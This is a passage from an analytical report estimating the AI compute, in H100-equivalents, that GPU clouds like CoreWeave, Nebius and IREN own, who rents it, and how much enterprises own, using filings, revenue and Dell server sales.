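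The newest chips will raise computing power per megawatt further. CoreWeave has started to install Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and reports that the first production work for one customer produced 4.8 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as on the first Blackwell racks. This figure measures the speed of one customer's software, so it doesn't convert into H100e. But a fleet with many Vera Rubins would have well over 864 H100e per MW.

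CoreWeave also owns chips that it hasn't switched on yet, and this stock may be growing. The company plans $37 billion to $39 billion of capital spending in 2026 and expects to end the year with more than 1.85 GW active. Filling the gigawatt this adds with Blackwells, at Epoch AI's price of just under $50,000 each, would cost roughly $23 billion. Much of the rest will presumably go on data centers and other equipment, but some is probably for chips that will be switched on in 2027.

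None of these estimates uses contracted power, the capacity a provider has arranged for the future. CoreWeave had more than 4.6 GW under contract in September. Converting that figure would give about 4 million H100e, but CoreWeave doesn't have most of that compute, and Nvidia may not have made the chips for it.

### Nebius

The compute owned by Nebius, a Nasdaq-listed Dutch GPU cloud, is harder to measure. In November 2025, Nebius (2025) told investors it expected to have 2.5 GW of power under contract and 800 MW to 1 GW connected by the end of 2026. It counted power as connected once the data center was fully built. Connected power can therefore exceed active power, because a finished data center may not have its GPUs yet.

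Revenue is a better guide to the chips in use. Nebius (2026) reported $980.8 million for the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from its AI cloud. But about $325 million of this was non-recurring, according to Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026). The non-recurring revenue came from what Nebius calls its asset-light model, in which partners pay for the computing capacity, and presumably own the chips, while Nebius contributes its designs and cloud platform. That leaves about $650 million of ordinary AI cloud revenue.

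At Epoch AI's prices, $650 million a quarter would rent about 185,000 H100s or 120,000 Blackwells, so Nebius would have had 185,000 to 305,000 H100e running on average, depending on the mix. Zacks reports that Nebius's average price per GPU-hour rose by more than 20 percent during the quarter, and at higher prices the same revenue requires fewer chips. A range of 150,000 to 300,000 H100e allows for this.

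Zacks also gives Nebius an annualized revenue run rate of $6.4 billion, which would suggest a fleet more than twice as large. That rate equals $1.6 billion a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with the company's forecast of about $3 billion for all of 2026. The run rate may reflect capacity that opened in the last weeks of the quarter, or may include some of the one-off revenue. Some capacity that Nebius had expected from other companies in 2026 won't arrive until the first half of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Arkady Volozh Eyes Pre-Tax Breakeven By 2027-End* (2026).

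Nebius may still own considerably more compute than it had running. It reported capital spending of more than $7 billion in the quarter. If half of that went on Blackwells at about $50,000 each, Nebius would have bought another 175,000 H100e.

### IREN

IREN is moving its data centers from Bitcoin mining to AI. It was still mining at some sites in the autumn of 2026 and aimed to substantially finish the change by the end of the year, according to The Block's *IREN's bitcoin mining revenue drops 58% as firm plans full exit* (2026). Its total power would therefore be a very poor basis for estimating how many GPUs it has, because the total includes power for mining machines, which can't do AI work.

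IREN has disclosed enough to count its GPUs directly. In November 2025, it referred to an existing deployment of 23,000 GPUs. In August 2026, IREN (2026) announced that it had delivered Horizon 1, the first of four 50 MW installations for Microsoft at its site in Childress, Texas. It had planned 76,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for the four installations, or 19,000 in each. Adding Horizon 1's 19,000 to the existing 23,000 gives a total of about 42,000 GPUs.

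IREN's revenue supports this count. In late August, the company put the annual revenue run rate of its operating GPUs at $1 billion, which it calculates mainly by multiplying the hourly price of each GPU under contract by the 8,760 hours in a year. For 42,000 GPUs, that works out to about $2.70 an hour per GPU, between Epoch AI's prices for the two generations of chip.

The GB300 is a Blackwell GPU, so Horizon 1 holds about 47,500 H100e, or 950 per MW. The 23,000 earlier GPUs add between 23,000 H100e (if they are all H100s or H200s) and 57,500 (if they are all Blackwells). IREN therefore had about 70,000 to 105,000 H100e at the end of August.

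IREN's plans are much larger. It set a target of 140,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 and says it has a pipeline of more than 5 GW of data centers. That is more than CoreWeave's 4.6 GW of contracted power, but CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was about 18 times IREN's AI revenue. In late August, three of the four Microsoft installations were still unfinished. According to IBTimes AU's *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (2026), IREN has since postponed its target of more than $4 billion in annual run-rate revenue from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027.

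### The providers side by side

Lambda, Crusoe, Nscale and Together AI don't appear to publish the number or active power of the GPUs they own. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported only that Lambda's revenue, like that of Nebius, was a small fraction of CoreWeave's, and that information on Crusoe's wholly owned compute is not easily available. IBTimes AU names Nscale, IREN and Nebius as companies involved in data-center projects for Microsoft, but that doesn't show how many chips Nscale has today.

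| Provider | Evidence on chips in operation | Date | Estimated H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | More than 1.7 GW active | 30 September 2026 | 1.5–1.7 million |
| Nebius | About $650 million of recurring AI cloud revenue in the quarter | July–September 2026 | 150,000–300,000 |
| IREN | About 42,000 GPUs | Late August 2026 | 70,000–105,000 |
| Lambda | Revenue a small fraction of CoreWeave's | April 2026 | No sound basis |
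| Crusoe | Large sites, but little information on its own chips | April 2026 | No sound basis |
| Nscale | Data-center projects for Microsoft | November 2026 | No sound basis |
| Together AI | No usable figure | – | No sound basis |

The Nebius estimate is the weakest of the three, and estimates like it will probably become less accurate. CoreWeave's whole fleet earned revenue at an annual rate of about $9 million per megawatt in the third quarter. Nebius's new contracts are worth more than $25 million per megawatt a year, according to Zacks, and IREN reports more than $20 million for its recent three-year contracts. Some of this increase may reflect newer chips that do more work per megawatt, but prices have also risen. Using 2025 prices to estimate the number of chips from 2027 revenue will therefore give too high a count.

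### Companies that build sites for other owners

A company can run a lot of data-center power and own very few chips. For example, crediting Crusoe with Oracle's GPUs at Abilene would count the same million H100e twice, once under Crusoe and once under Oracle, and would make Crusoe look like the only provider close to CoreWeave's size. Crusoe also has its own cloud business, so its chip count should not be zero.

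Core Scientific, another company that started in Bitcoin mining, presents the same difficulty. Epoch AI notes that it reports its capacity in IT power, but that figure can't be converted directly into chips it owns, because it mainly leases space to companies that bring their own, including CoreWeave. Fluidstack, a GPU cloud, is developing a data center with Anthropic that appears to be connected with Anthropic's order for Google's TPUs, and Epoch AI calls the project's ownership complicated. The Block reports that two more Bitcoin miners, MARA and CleanSpark, have moved into AI infrastructure, but that doesn't establish whether they buy GPUs or only provide the power and buildings.

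Nvidia also has a cloud division, but it reportedly rents its capacity from Oracle and GPU clouds. Epoch AI knows of no large data centers where Nvidia runs chips it owns, so counting Nvidia's cloud as a separate provider would probably mostly count the same chips twice.

### How many other providers there are

Nobody seems to have published a full list of GPU clouds and their chips. Structure Research's *Market Share Report*, which sells for $9,500, tracks 14 companies individually and another 38 neocloud and sovereign operators as a group. Its totals for capacity owned by companies and capacity used by customers must be equal, so that a chip isn't counted for both CoreWeave and a customer. The 38 operators are a minimum, since a research firm has little reason to track a provider with a few hundred GPUs.

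GPU clouds vary greatly in size. CoreWeave was larger than the next 15 GPU clouds in the United States and Europe combined, according to a third-party estimate that CoreWeave cited and Epoch AI reported in spring 2026. Epoch AI doesn't specify whether "larger" refers to chips, power or revenue. If it refers to computing capacity at the end of 2025, those 15 companies together owned less than about 850,000 H100e, an average of less than 57,000 each. That average is equivalent to about 23,000 Blackwells, which would need roughly 50 MW.

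This claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's view that GPU clouds may own a majority of the Nvidia compute outside the large identified buyers. That compute was about 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a majority would be at least 1.7 million. If the next 15 providers in the United States and Europe owned no more than half of that 1.7 million, then still smaller companies and providers elsewhere, mostly in Asia, the Middle East and Canada, must have owned the other 850,000 or more. They could well have owned several hundred thousand H100e, but 850,000 seems high.

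Smuggling could explain much of the gap. The 3.4 million includes chips that ended up in China illegally, and subtracting Epoch AI's highest estimate of 1.6 million leaves 1.8 million. GPU clouds could then own half of the remainder with about 900,000 H100e, which would make CoreWeave's claim easy to believe. Epoch AI recounts an allegation that Megaspeed, a GPU cloud in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that some of the missing chips may have gone to China. If the allegation is true, a list of Megaspeed's purchases would greatly overstate its fleet.

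CoreWeave's lead has probably narrowed in 2026 but remains very large. Its third-quarter revenue was 2.7 times that of a year earlier, while Nebius's was 6.7 times as high. The ratio of CoreWeave's revenue to Nebius's fell over that year from more than nine to between five and six, even excluding Nebius's one-off revenue. IREN's AI revenue nearly tripled in one quarter. Nebius and IREN started from a much smaller base, however, and CoreWeave still added more than 200 MW between July and September, four times the size of Horizon 1.

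### Sovereign AI

GPU clouds make many of the government-backed purchases that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", so adding the two groups together would count many chips twice. The overlap is hard to measure, partly because "sovereign AI" is a marketing term without a clear definition, as Epoch AI points out.

Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $194 billion in the year to January 2026. Sovereign AI's share of about 15 percent would be about $29 billion, enough to buy roughly 580,000 Blackwell GPUs (1.5 million H100e) at about $50,000 each. The real number may be lower because some of the money was spent on older chips, but it would still be more than everything CoreWeave owned at the end of that year.

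Nvidia attributes the "sovereign" category mainly to customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Nebius is headquartered in Amsterdam and Nscale in London, so their orders may explain much of the Dutch and British sales. It's not clear how Nvidia classifies GPUs that a company like Nebius installs in an American data center. If Nvidia goes by the customer's headquarters, some "sovereign" compute may be in the United States and serve American companies.

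The 1.5 million H100e could also overlap somewhat with the compute of the hyperscalers, which have data centers in many of the same countries. Epoch AI can't rule this out but thinks the overlap is small, given where Nvidia locates the customers. A small part must belong to public institutions that bought their own machines, but most probably belongs to GPU clouds and telecommunications companies that rent out GPUs in their home markets.

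The size of these purchases is another reason to doubt that the next 15 American and European providers together had less compute than CoreWeave. Three of the five countries are in Europe. If European companies bought even half of the 1.5 million H100e, they would hold 750,000 of the 850,000 possible under CoreWeave's claim, before counting their earlier purchases or American providers such as Lambda. The claim could still be true if Singapore and Canada took most of the sovereign chips, or if many had not been installed by the time of the comparison. The third-party estimate may also have compared revenue, which lags behind purchases by months.

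### A range for the whole class

At the end of 2025, CoreWeave owned about 0.85 million H100e. The other GPU clouds, enterprises, universities and public laboratories together owned between 1.8 and 3.1 million, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's guess that the other GPU clouds owned most of this compute is plausible, but Epoch gives no calculation, so the range should allow for the guess to be wrong. If these clouds owned a third of the low estimate, they had 0.6 million H100e, and if they owned 70 percent of the high estimate, they had about 2.2 million. With CoreWeave included, GPU clouds owned roughly 1.5 to 3 million H100e, or 8 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute. CoreWeave owned roughly 30 to 60 percent of that total.

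The total was much higher by late 2026. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and other enterprises came to $120 billion in the three quarters to October, enough to buy about 2.4 million Blackwells, or 6 million H100e. If GPU clouds bought half to three-quarters of that, they added 3 to 4.5 million H100e and owned about 4.5 to 7.5 million by the end of October, including chips still in transit or in storage. CoreWeave's 1.5 to 1.7 million H100e in operation would be a fifth to two-fifths of that total, but this understates its share because it excludes chips CoreWeave hasn't installed.

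GPU clouds' share of world compute has changed less, because the hyperscalers were also buying heavily. If GPU clouds keep pace with the other owners outside the large identified buyers, they will have about 9 to 17 percent of the world total at the end of 2026.

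## Who uses the compute that GPU clouds own

The largest customers of GPU clouds include the companies that already own or use most of the world's other AI chips, so even a large cloud can have little capacity left for smaller customers. CoreWeave publishes the best evidence on this, although it doesn't name its main customers.

### CoreWeave's revenue and backlog

In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported that "Customer A" provided 45 percent of its revenue and "Customer B" 20 percent. No other customer provided as much as 10 percent. A year earlier, Customer A had provided 72 percent and Customer B less than 10 percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that the two are almost certainly Microsoft, which has long been CoreWeave's dominant customer, and OpenAI.

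Some of the other 35 percent probably came from large companies. A "Customer C" owed 22 percent of CoreWeave's unpaid bills at the end of March but provided less than 10 percent of the quarter's revenue. This would fit a big customer whose contract had just begun, since CoreWeave often bills in advance. Meta is an obvious candidate because its capacity was still coming online, but we can't confirm this from the filing. If two large companies each fell just short of 10 percent, hyperscalers and frontier labs would have provided nearly 85 percent of revenue. A range of 65 to 85 percent seems reasonable for their share of revenue. Their share of the chips may be a little higher if they get volume discounts.

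CoreWeave's backlog, which is what customers have committed to pay for later, looks much less concentrated than its quarterly revenue. No customer made up more than 35 percent of the backlog in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 85 percent at the start of that year, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race*. But the change came mainly from adding other very large customers. Fortune (2025) attributed the jump in backlog that quarter, from $30 billion to $55.6 billion, to contracts with Meta, OpenAI and Poolside, a French AI startup. On its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), CoreWeave described the Meta and OpenAI contracts as diversification away from any single customer. That is true, but it doesn't mean that small customers were getting more of the chips.

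Constellation Research also reports that customers with investment-grade credit ratings held 60 percent of the backlog. If OpenAI was the largest customer, with close to 35 percent, and did not have an investment-grade rating, all the other customers without one, including Poolside, held only about 5 percent. This suggests that startups had very little of the backlog. It doesn't put an upper limit on the share of smaller customers, because some investment-grade customers will be ordinary companies.

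CoreWeave's backlog had grown to $132.5 billion by September 2026, about ten times the revenue it expects for the year. The backlog is a poor guide to who uses the chips now, because a five-year contract adds five times as much to it as a one-year contract for the same chips at the same price, and some of the contracted chips aren't installed yet. In March 2026, CoreWeave expected to earn only 36 percent of its contracted future revenue within two years.

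CoreWeave has many smaller customers. Its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) mentions the machinery maker Caterpillar, the trading firms Flow Traders and IMC, IBM, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that is hard to classify because it belongs to Google's parent. Committed contracts bring in 98 percent of CoreWeave's revenue, so very few of its customers rent by the hour without a commitment. Its service for running AI models on customers' behalf had booked just over $100 million of annual revenue by August, about 1 percent of the company's total at the time.

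### The contracts

The table lists large rental contracts. The H100e figures for Meta are calculated from each deal's annual value and Epoch AI's assumption that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour for rented compute in 2025.

| GPU cloud | Customer | Terms | Compute when fully delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | Up to about $22.4 billion across several contracts | Not stated |
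| CoreWeave | Meta | Up to about $14.2 billion through 2031 | About 175,000–220,000 H100e |
| Nebius | Meta | $3 billion over five years | About 45,000–57,000 H100e |
| IREN | Microsoft | Four 50 MW installations in Texas | 76,000 GPUs, or about 190,000 H100e |

CoreWeave (2025) disclosed the values of its own two deals. The OpenAI total would be 40 percent of CoreWeave's backlog at the time, more than the 35 percent limit for any one customer, so CoreWeave must have already delivered part of it or left part of it out of the backlog. CoreWeave signed another deal with Meta in April 2026, and Anthropic became a customer the same month.

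Chips can also take a long time to start running after a contract is signed. Epoch AI calculates that Meta was paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year in early 2026, about a third of the full rate under their $14.2 billion deal. IREN delivered its first installation for Microsoft only in August 2026, and at the end of that month the installation made up roughly half to two-thirds of the compute IREN had in operation. Nebius and Nscale also have projects for Microsoft, but the sizes of Nscale's and Lambda's fleets are unknown, so a customer's share of either fleet can't be calculated even if its contract is known.

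Rising prices distort contract values as well as revenue. SpaceX has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. This is almost three times the $3.96 that SemiAnalysis found for the newest Blackwells in August 2025, although SpaceX's price may cover more than the chips.

SpaceX also rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, its two data-center campuses near Memphis, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. This doesn't affect the size of the mid-tier, since SpaceX and Anthropic are both outside it. But SpaceX's rental to the startup Reflection AI, at $150 million a month, moves some compute to a smaller company.

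### Chips that Microsoft rents and may rent on

OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Microsoft also rents from CoreWeave. CoreWeave can therefore rent a chip to Microsoft while Microsoft rents it to OpenAI. Suppose this happens with 100,000 H100e. CoreWeave includes them in its active power, Microsoft can include them in its cloud capacity, and OpenAI includes them in the compute it uses. Adding the three companies' figures would give 300,000 H100e. Adding their revenue or spending would also double-count, because OpenAI's payment to Microsoft and Microsoft's payment to CoreWeave cover the same hours of computing.

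If each customer's share of CoreWeave's chips roughly matches its share of the company's revenue, Microsoft was renting about 350,000 of the 781,000 H100e that CoreWeave had running at the end of 2025, and OpenAI was renting about 155,000 directly. If Microsoft passed all of its share on to OpenAI, about 500,000 H100e, or nearly 30 percent of all the compute OpenAI used, would be counted in both CoreWeave's fleet and OpenAI's total.

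Microsoft doesn't appear to publish how much of the compute it gets from CoreWeave is rented to others. It could use some for its own products and rent some to ordinary customers of Azure, its cloud service. If a hospital rented a CoreWeave chip through Azure, CoreWeave's filing would count it as part of Microsoft, so the share attributed to the largest companies may be somewhat too high. CoreWeave also has the right to resell some of the capacity that customers have committed to, so the company that signed a contract may not be the one using the chips.

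Keeping separate totals for owners and final users avoids the double counting, as long as nobody adds the totals together. Nvidia has traced rented compute to its final user at least once, when it told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this company was very likely OpenAI.

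### What the frontier labs use

Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Users explorer in September 2026 to estimate how much compute five labs have available, regardless of who owns it. The explorer doesn't measure how heavily the labs use the chips.

| Lab, end of 2025 | Main evidence | Million H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own figure of 1.9 GW | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Estimated share of Google's chips | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
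| Anthropic | OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 GW | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Estimated share of Meta's chips, plus rentals | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Chips in the Memphis data centers, plus rentals | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of those for labs that rent compute. Epoch AI converts the power OpenAI added each year into chips, assuming the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at about that time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the power-based estimate.

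Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo puts Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or its chips may have been cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of Anthropic's power.

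To estimate how much compute Google's and Meta's AI labs use, Epoch AI starts with the chips each company owns, removes those that probably weren't running yet, and estimates the lab's share of the rest. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of that half and that DeepMind accounts for 57 percent of the other half, for a total of 46 percent. At Meta, the main competing use is the software that recommends posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab uses about half of the company's running compute but calls this a rough guess.

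OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100e. That was 22 percent of the compute running worldwide if chips take one quarter to install, or 30 percent if they take two. In May 2026, Epoch AI had estimated their share at 20 to 30 percent. The explorer's estimate agrees with that range, but it isn't independent confirmation because both estimates use the same power figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding the labs at Google and Meta brings the total to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 to 51 percent.

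These totals also differ in whether they include compute used to sell a lab's models through another company's cloud. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, Epoch AI leaves the compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't pay for it. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. When Amazon or Google sells access to Anthropic's models, Epoch AI includes the compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it.

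### How much of the GPU clouds' fleet serves smaller customers

CoreWeave owned 0.85 million H100e at the end of 2025. If hyperscalers and frontier labs used 65 to 85 percent of that compute, they would have used between 0.55 and 0.72 million H100e.

There is much less evidence about the other GPU clouds, which together owned between 0.6 and 2.2 million H100e. The largest companies probably used a smaller share of these fleets than of CoreWeave's. IREN had not yet delivered its first Microsoft installation, and Epoch AI thinks Meta's rental deals were probably not yet active on a large scale. Many of the other clouds serve their home markets in Europe and Asia. It seems plausible that the largest companies used 10 to 40 percent of these fleets, but this is a guess.

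These assumptions imply that hyperscalers and frontier labs used between a quarter and two-thirds of the GPU clouds' compute, or 0.6 to 1.6 million H100e. Smaller customers used the rest, 0.5 to 2.2 million H100e.

The large companies' share has probably risen at the other clouds since then, as IREN and Nebius began to deliver on their big contracts. The change at CoreWeave is harder to tell. Its chips are effectively sold out, with several customers competing for each GPU that comes online, and it raised prices by about 25 percent in July 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, so it can outbid most startups. But CoreWeave has also arranged $2.6 billion of financing for shorter contracts, which may suit smaller companies better.

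More detail from CoreWeave would narrow the estimate only slightly, because the uncertainty about its customers is less than 0.2 million H100e. The estimate would improve much more if the other clouds published how many chips they have running and what share goes to hyperscalers, frontier labs and everyone else. A list of customers above 10 percent of revenue isn't enough, since a cloud with 12 equally large customers would list none of them. Microsoft and the other large renters could also state how much capacity they rent from GPU clouds and how much of that they rent out to others.

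### The mid-tier by owner and by user

Enterprises, universities and public laboratories mostly use their own chips. A second total for the mid-tier therefore excludes only the GPU cloud compute that hyperscalers and frontier labs rent.

| Mid-tier compute, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| By owner | 2.6–3.9 | 13–20% |
| By user | 1.4–3.2 | 7–16% |

The user total counts all the compute Microsoft rents from CoreWeave as Microsoft's. If Microsoft re-rented all of it to ordinary Azure customers, the total would be almost 0.4 million H100e higher. The user total also leaves out smaller companies that rent chips owned by hyperscalers, because those chips would be switched off with the rest of the hyperscaler's fleet. These companies use a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's cloud business alone had about 1.1 million H100e running for purposes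 other than DeepMind's models, although some of that went to Anthropic.

The two totals differ by 0.6 to 1.6 million H100e. The largest companies would still be able to use that compute if a cut exempted every mid-tier owner.

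## What companies own for their own use

AI chips that companies own for their own use are harder to measure than those in GPU clouds. A GPU cloud tells investors how much capacity it has because it rents that capacity out, while a carmaker or a bank that runs AI on its own chips has much less reason to publish a number. The best evidence comes from Tesla, which has published a figure, and from the companies that sell AI servers.

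### Why companies buy instead of renting

Epoch AI gives control and data privacy as examples of why companies buy their own compute. Dell Technologies (2026) made a similar case on its May earnings call, where it described a product that runs Google's Gemini models on a customer's own premises, for customers with rules about privacy or where their data can be stored. Dell has an interest in this argument because it sells AI servers, and its example doesn't show how many companies buy for that reason.

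Whether buying costs less than renting depends mostly on how steadily a company uses the chips. At Epoch AI's 2025 rental price of $3 an hour, renting a Blackwell GPU around the clock costs about $26,000 a year, compared with just under $50,000 to buy one. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an owner spends 20 to 30 cents an hour on power and cooling, so buying pays for itself in a little over two years. A company that needs the GPU only half the time, and can rent it by the hour, would take more than four years to recover the purchase price. By then, newer chips would do almost three times as much computing per dollar, if they keep improving at the 30 percent a year that Epoch estimates.

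This calculation somewhat favors buying because it leaves out staff, building space and interest. GPU clouds have raised their rents since 2025, but a memory shortage has also pushed up server prices, according to TechRadar's *HPE and Dell both claim they're "a different company"*. It's not clear whether buying has become cheaper or more expensive relative to renting.

Dell's own use of AI is one example of a steady load. On its February earnings call, Dell Technologies (2026) said that the coding assistants it introduced two years earlier had used some GPU capacity, and that the software-writing agents it added in mid-2025 needed far more. By late 2026, Dell had more than 100,000 personal agents running on a given day, according to MarketBeat's *Dell Technologies Sees $60 Billion in AI Orders as Supply Crunch Looms*. A company with that much daily work has good reason to own its chips, although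 Dell, unusually, can build its own servers.

### From one server to Tesla

Corporate fleets range from a single server with eight GPUs to clusters of tens of thousands. The table shows the power and price of fleets of different sizes, based on Epoch AI's figures for Blackwell GPUs.

| Fleet | H100e | IT power | Approximate hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server with eight B200s | 20 | 17 kW | $400,000 |
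| One rack with 72 B200s | 180 | 150 kW | $3.6 million |
| Cluster of 10,000 B200s | 25,000 | 21 MW | $500 million |
| Tesla's training compute, September 2025 | 120,000 | 100–180 MW | Probably over $2 billion |

Tesla's figure comes from a 2025 investor presentation that Epoch AI cites. Epoch thinks most or all of the chips are Nvidia GPUs, and takes "training" to mean all of Tesla's research and development. Tesla doesn't explain how it converts its chips to H100-equivalents, so its unit may differ slightly from Epoch's. The power range in the table runs from what the fleet would draw if it were all B200s to what it would draw if it were all H100s.

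Tesla had about 0.75 percent of the AI compute sold worldwide by then. That is small compared with a hyperscaler's share, but more than twice the average for the 15 GPU clouds that rank behind CoreWeave in the United States and Europe. This comparison assumes that CoreWeave's claim to be larger than all 15 combined refers to computing capacity. On that basis, Tesla, a carmaker, would be on a list of the largest mid-tier owners. Tesla's figure is more than a year old, so it may have much more compute now.

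Other large companies that use a lot of AI do not necessarily own similar fleets. CoreWeave customers such as Caterpillar and Flow Traders may also own GPUs, but the chips they rent do not count toward the enterprise total. A telecommunications company counts as an enterprise when it uses GPUs to run its own network, but as a GPU cloud when it rents them to local businesses.

### Chips that don't count

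The enterprise total excludes gaming cards, workstations and the chips in vehicles. Tesla's cars do most of their AI processing on board, with custom hardware. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its world total, so counting them for Tesla would exaggerate its share. They would also be hard to combine to train a large model, because they are spread across separate cars. Gaming cards are consumer devices, which Buterin wanted to leave alone.

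Workstations are harder to classify. Dell now sells a desktop computer with Nvidia's GB300, the same product line that IREN installed for Microsoft in Texas. Whether a cut would cover that desktop depends on what counts as industrial-scale hardware. This matters little for the estimate while companies buy few of these desktops, but it could matter a lot for enforcement if the desktops become common.

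Ordinary servers don't count either, even when they run AI. MarketBeat reports that Dell's fastest-growing server segment is for running AI agents, with demand from financial services, pharmaceutical and semiconductor companies. These servers cost only about twice as much as traditional ones, so they are unlikely to contain eight data-center GPUs. In February, Dell also described financial traders running AI on conventional processors. A bank could therefore greatly expand its use of AI without adding much to the H100e total.

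### Counting companies doesn't count chips

Surveys of on-premises AI use can show how common it is, but not these companies' share of the world's compute, because they count a firm with one GPU server the same as Tesla. Suppose that 6,000 companies each own one server with eight Blackwells. Together they would have 120,000 H100e, as much as Tesla had in September 2025. A survey of all 6,001 companies would count Tesla as just one of them, even though it owned half of their combined compute.

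The answers are also ambiguous. A company might say it runs AI on its premises whether it has a large GPU cluster or a small model on an ordinary server. A company that owns GPUs but keeps them in a rented data center might say it doesn't.

Dell's customer numbers have the same weakness. Dell reported more than 4,000 AI customers in February 2026, more than 5,000 in May and more than 7,500 in November. *Dell AI Backlog Hits $132.3B* (Burke, 2026) reports that Dell added 4,500 customers in three quarters, about 1,000 more than the difference between the February and November totals. Dell may have rounded the totals down, or may define customers differently in the two cases.

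Most of these customers are presumably enterprises, because there are far fewer than 7,500 GPU clouds. Together they would have 150,000 H100e if each owned one server with eight Blackwells, or 1.5 million if each owned ten such servers. The customer count is consistent with either total, so only sales in dollars can narrow the range.

### Estimating the fleet from server sales

Dell is the most useful server maker for this purpose because it sells so much. It shipped more than $25 billion of AI servers in the year to January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Dell then reported $22 billion of AI server revenue in the quarter to October 2026 and forecast $78 billion for the year to January 2027.

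Those sales include purchases by GPU clouds, governments and frontier labs. Late in 2025, Parameter's *Dell stock gains as strong AI demand powers past Q3 revenue miss* named xAI and CoreWeave among Dell's key customers and mentioned a deal to supply IREN with GB300 systems for Microsoft's use. IREN valued the deal at about $5.8 billion, including ancillary equipment, which is about 7 percent of Dell's forecast for the year.

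In February, an analyst asked Dell how its AI orders divide among enterprises, GPU clouds and governments. Chief operating officer Jeff Clarke said Dell tracks all three but declined to give the numbers on the call. Dell has since said that enterprise AI revenue reached a record and that enterprise and government customers are the fastest-growing parts of its backlog. Neither statement gives enterprises' share of AI orders, which could still be small despite the growth.

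Enterprises may account for a minority of the revenue. Dell booked about $60 billion of AI orders in each of two consecutive quarters, and it says it checks whether customers have the capital, land and power they need. This suggests large projects, since a company buying five servers doesn't need land. CNA's *Dell lifts annual forecasts after record quarter on surging AI server demand* attributes the results to "soaring enterprise demand", but it also mentions cloud providers among the buyers, so "enterprise" there may mean businesses in general.

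HPE, another large server maker, had about $2.5 billion in AI systems revenue in its latest quarter, about a ninth of Dell's, according to TechRadar. *HP Aktie*, a German market note from the broker XTB, reports $5.7 billion of new AI orders for the same quarter. The cloud company Vultr placed a $1.2 billion order with HPE in September, so it probably accounted for about a fifth of those orders. Even at HPE, AI sales are a poor measure of what ordinary companies buy.

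Supermicro is also a major seller of Nvidia servers. In 2026, US prosecutors accused several of its employees of smuggling at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion, worth of these servers to China, according to Epoch AI. At $50,000 per GPU, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 Blackwells, or 125,000 H100e. An estimate that treated those sales as ordinary corporate purchases would add about as much compute to the enterprise total as Tesla owns.

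None of these figures covers enterprise purchases alone, so the calculation relies on two assumptions: enterprises account for 10 to 25 percent of Dell's AI server revenue, and Dell supplies between a third and a half of the AI servers that enterprises buy.

| | Year to January 2026 | Year to January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Dell's AI server revenue | $25 billion | $78 billion (forecast) |
| Sales to enterprises, at 10–25% | $2.5–6.3 billion | $7.8–19.5 billion |
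| Blackwells, at $50,000 each | 50,000–125,000 | 156,000–390,000 |
| H100e from Dell | 0.13–0.31 million | 0.39–0.98 million |
| **H100e from all server makers** | **0.25–0.94 million** | **0.8–2.9 million** |

The 10 to 25 percent range is a guess, but it implies plausible spending per customer. If 7,500 enterprises accounted for the sales in the right-hand column, they would spend an average of $1 million to $2.6 million each in the year, enough for about three to six eight-GPU servers.

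Slightly more evidence supports the assumption about Dell's position. Nvidia reports sales to customers outside Hyperscale in a category called ACIE. On Nvidia's revised figures, Dell's AI server revenue equalled 46 percent of ACIE sales in the quarter to October 2026 and about 36 percent in the year to January 2026. Under the original classification, which put more of Nvidia's sales in ACIE, the full-year figure was about 29 percent. But Dell's revenue includes memory and other parts that Nvidia doesn't make, as well as some sales that Nvidia counts under Hyperscale. Dell's share of the chips in this market is therefore lower than those percentages, though its share may be higher among enterprises than among GPU clouds.

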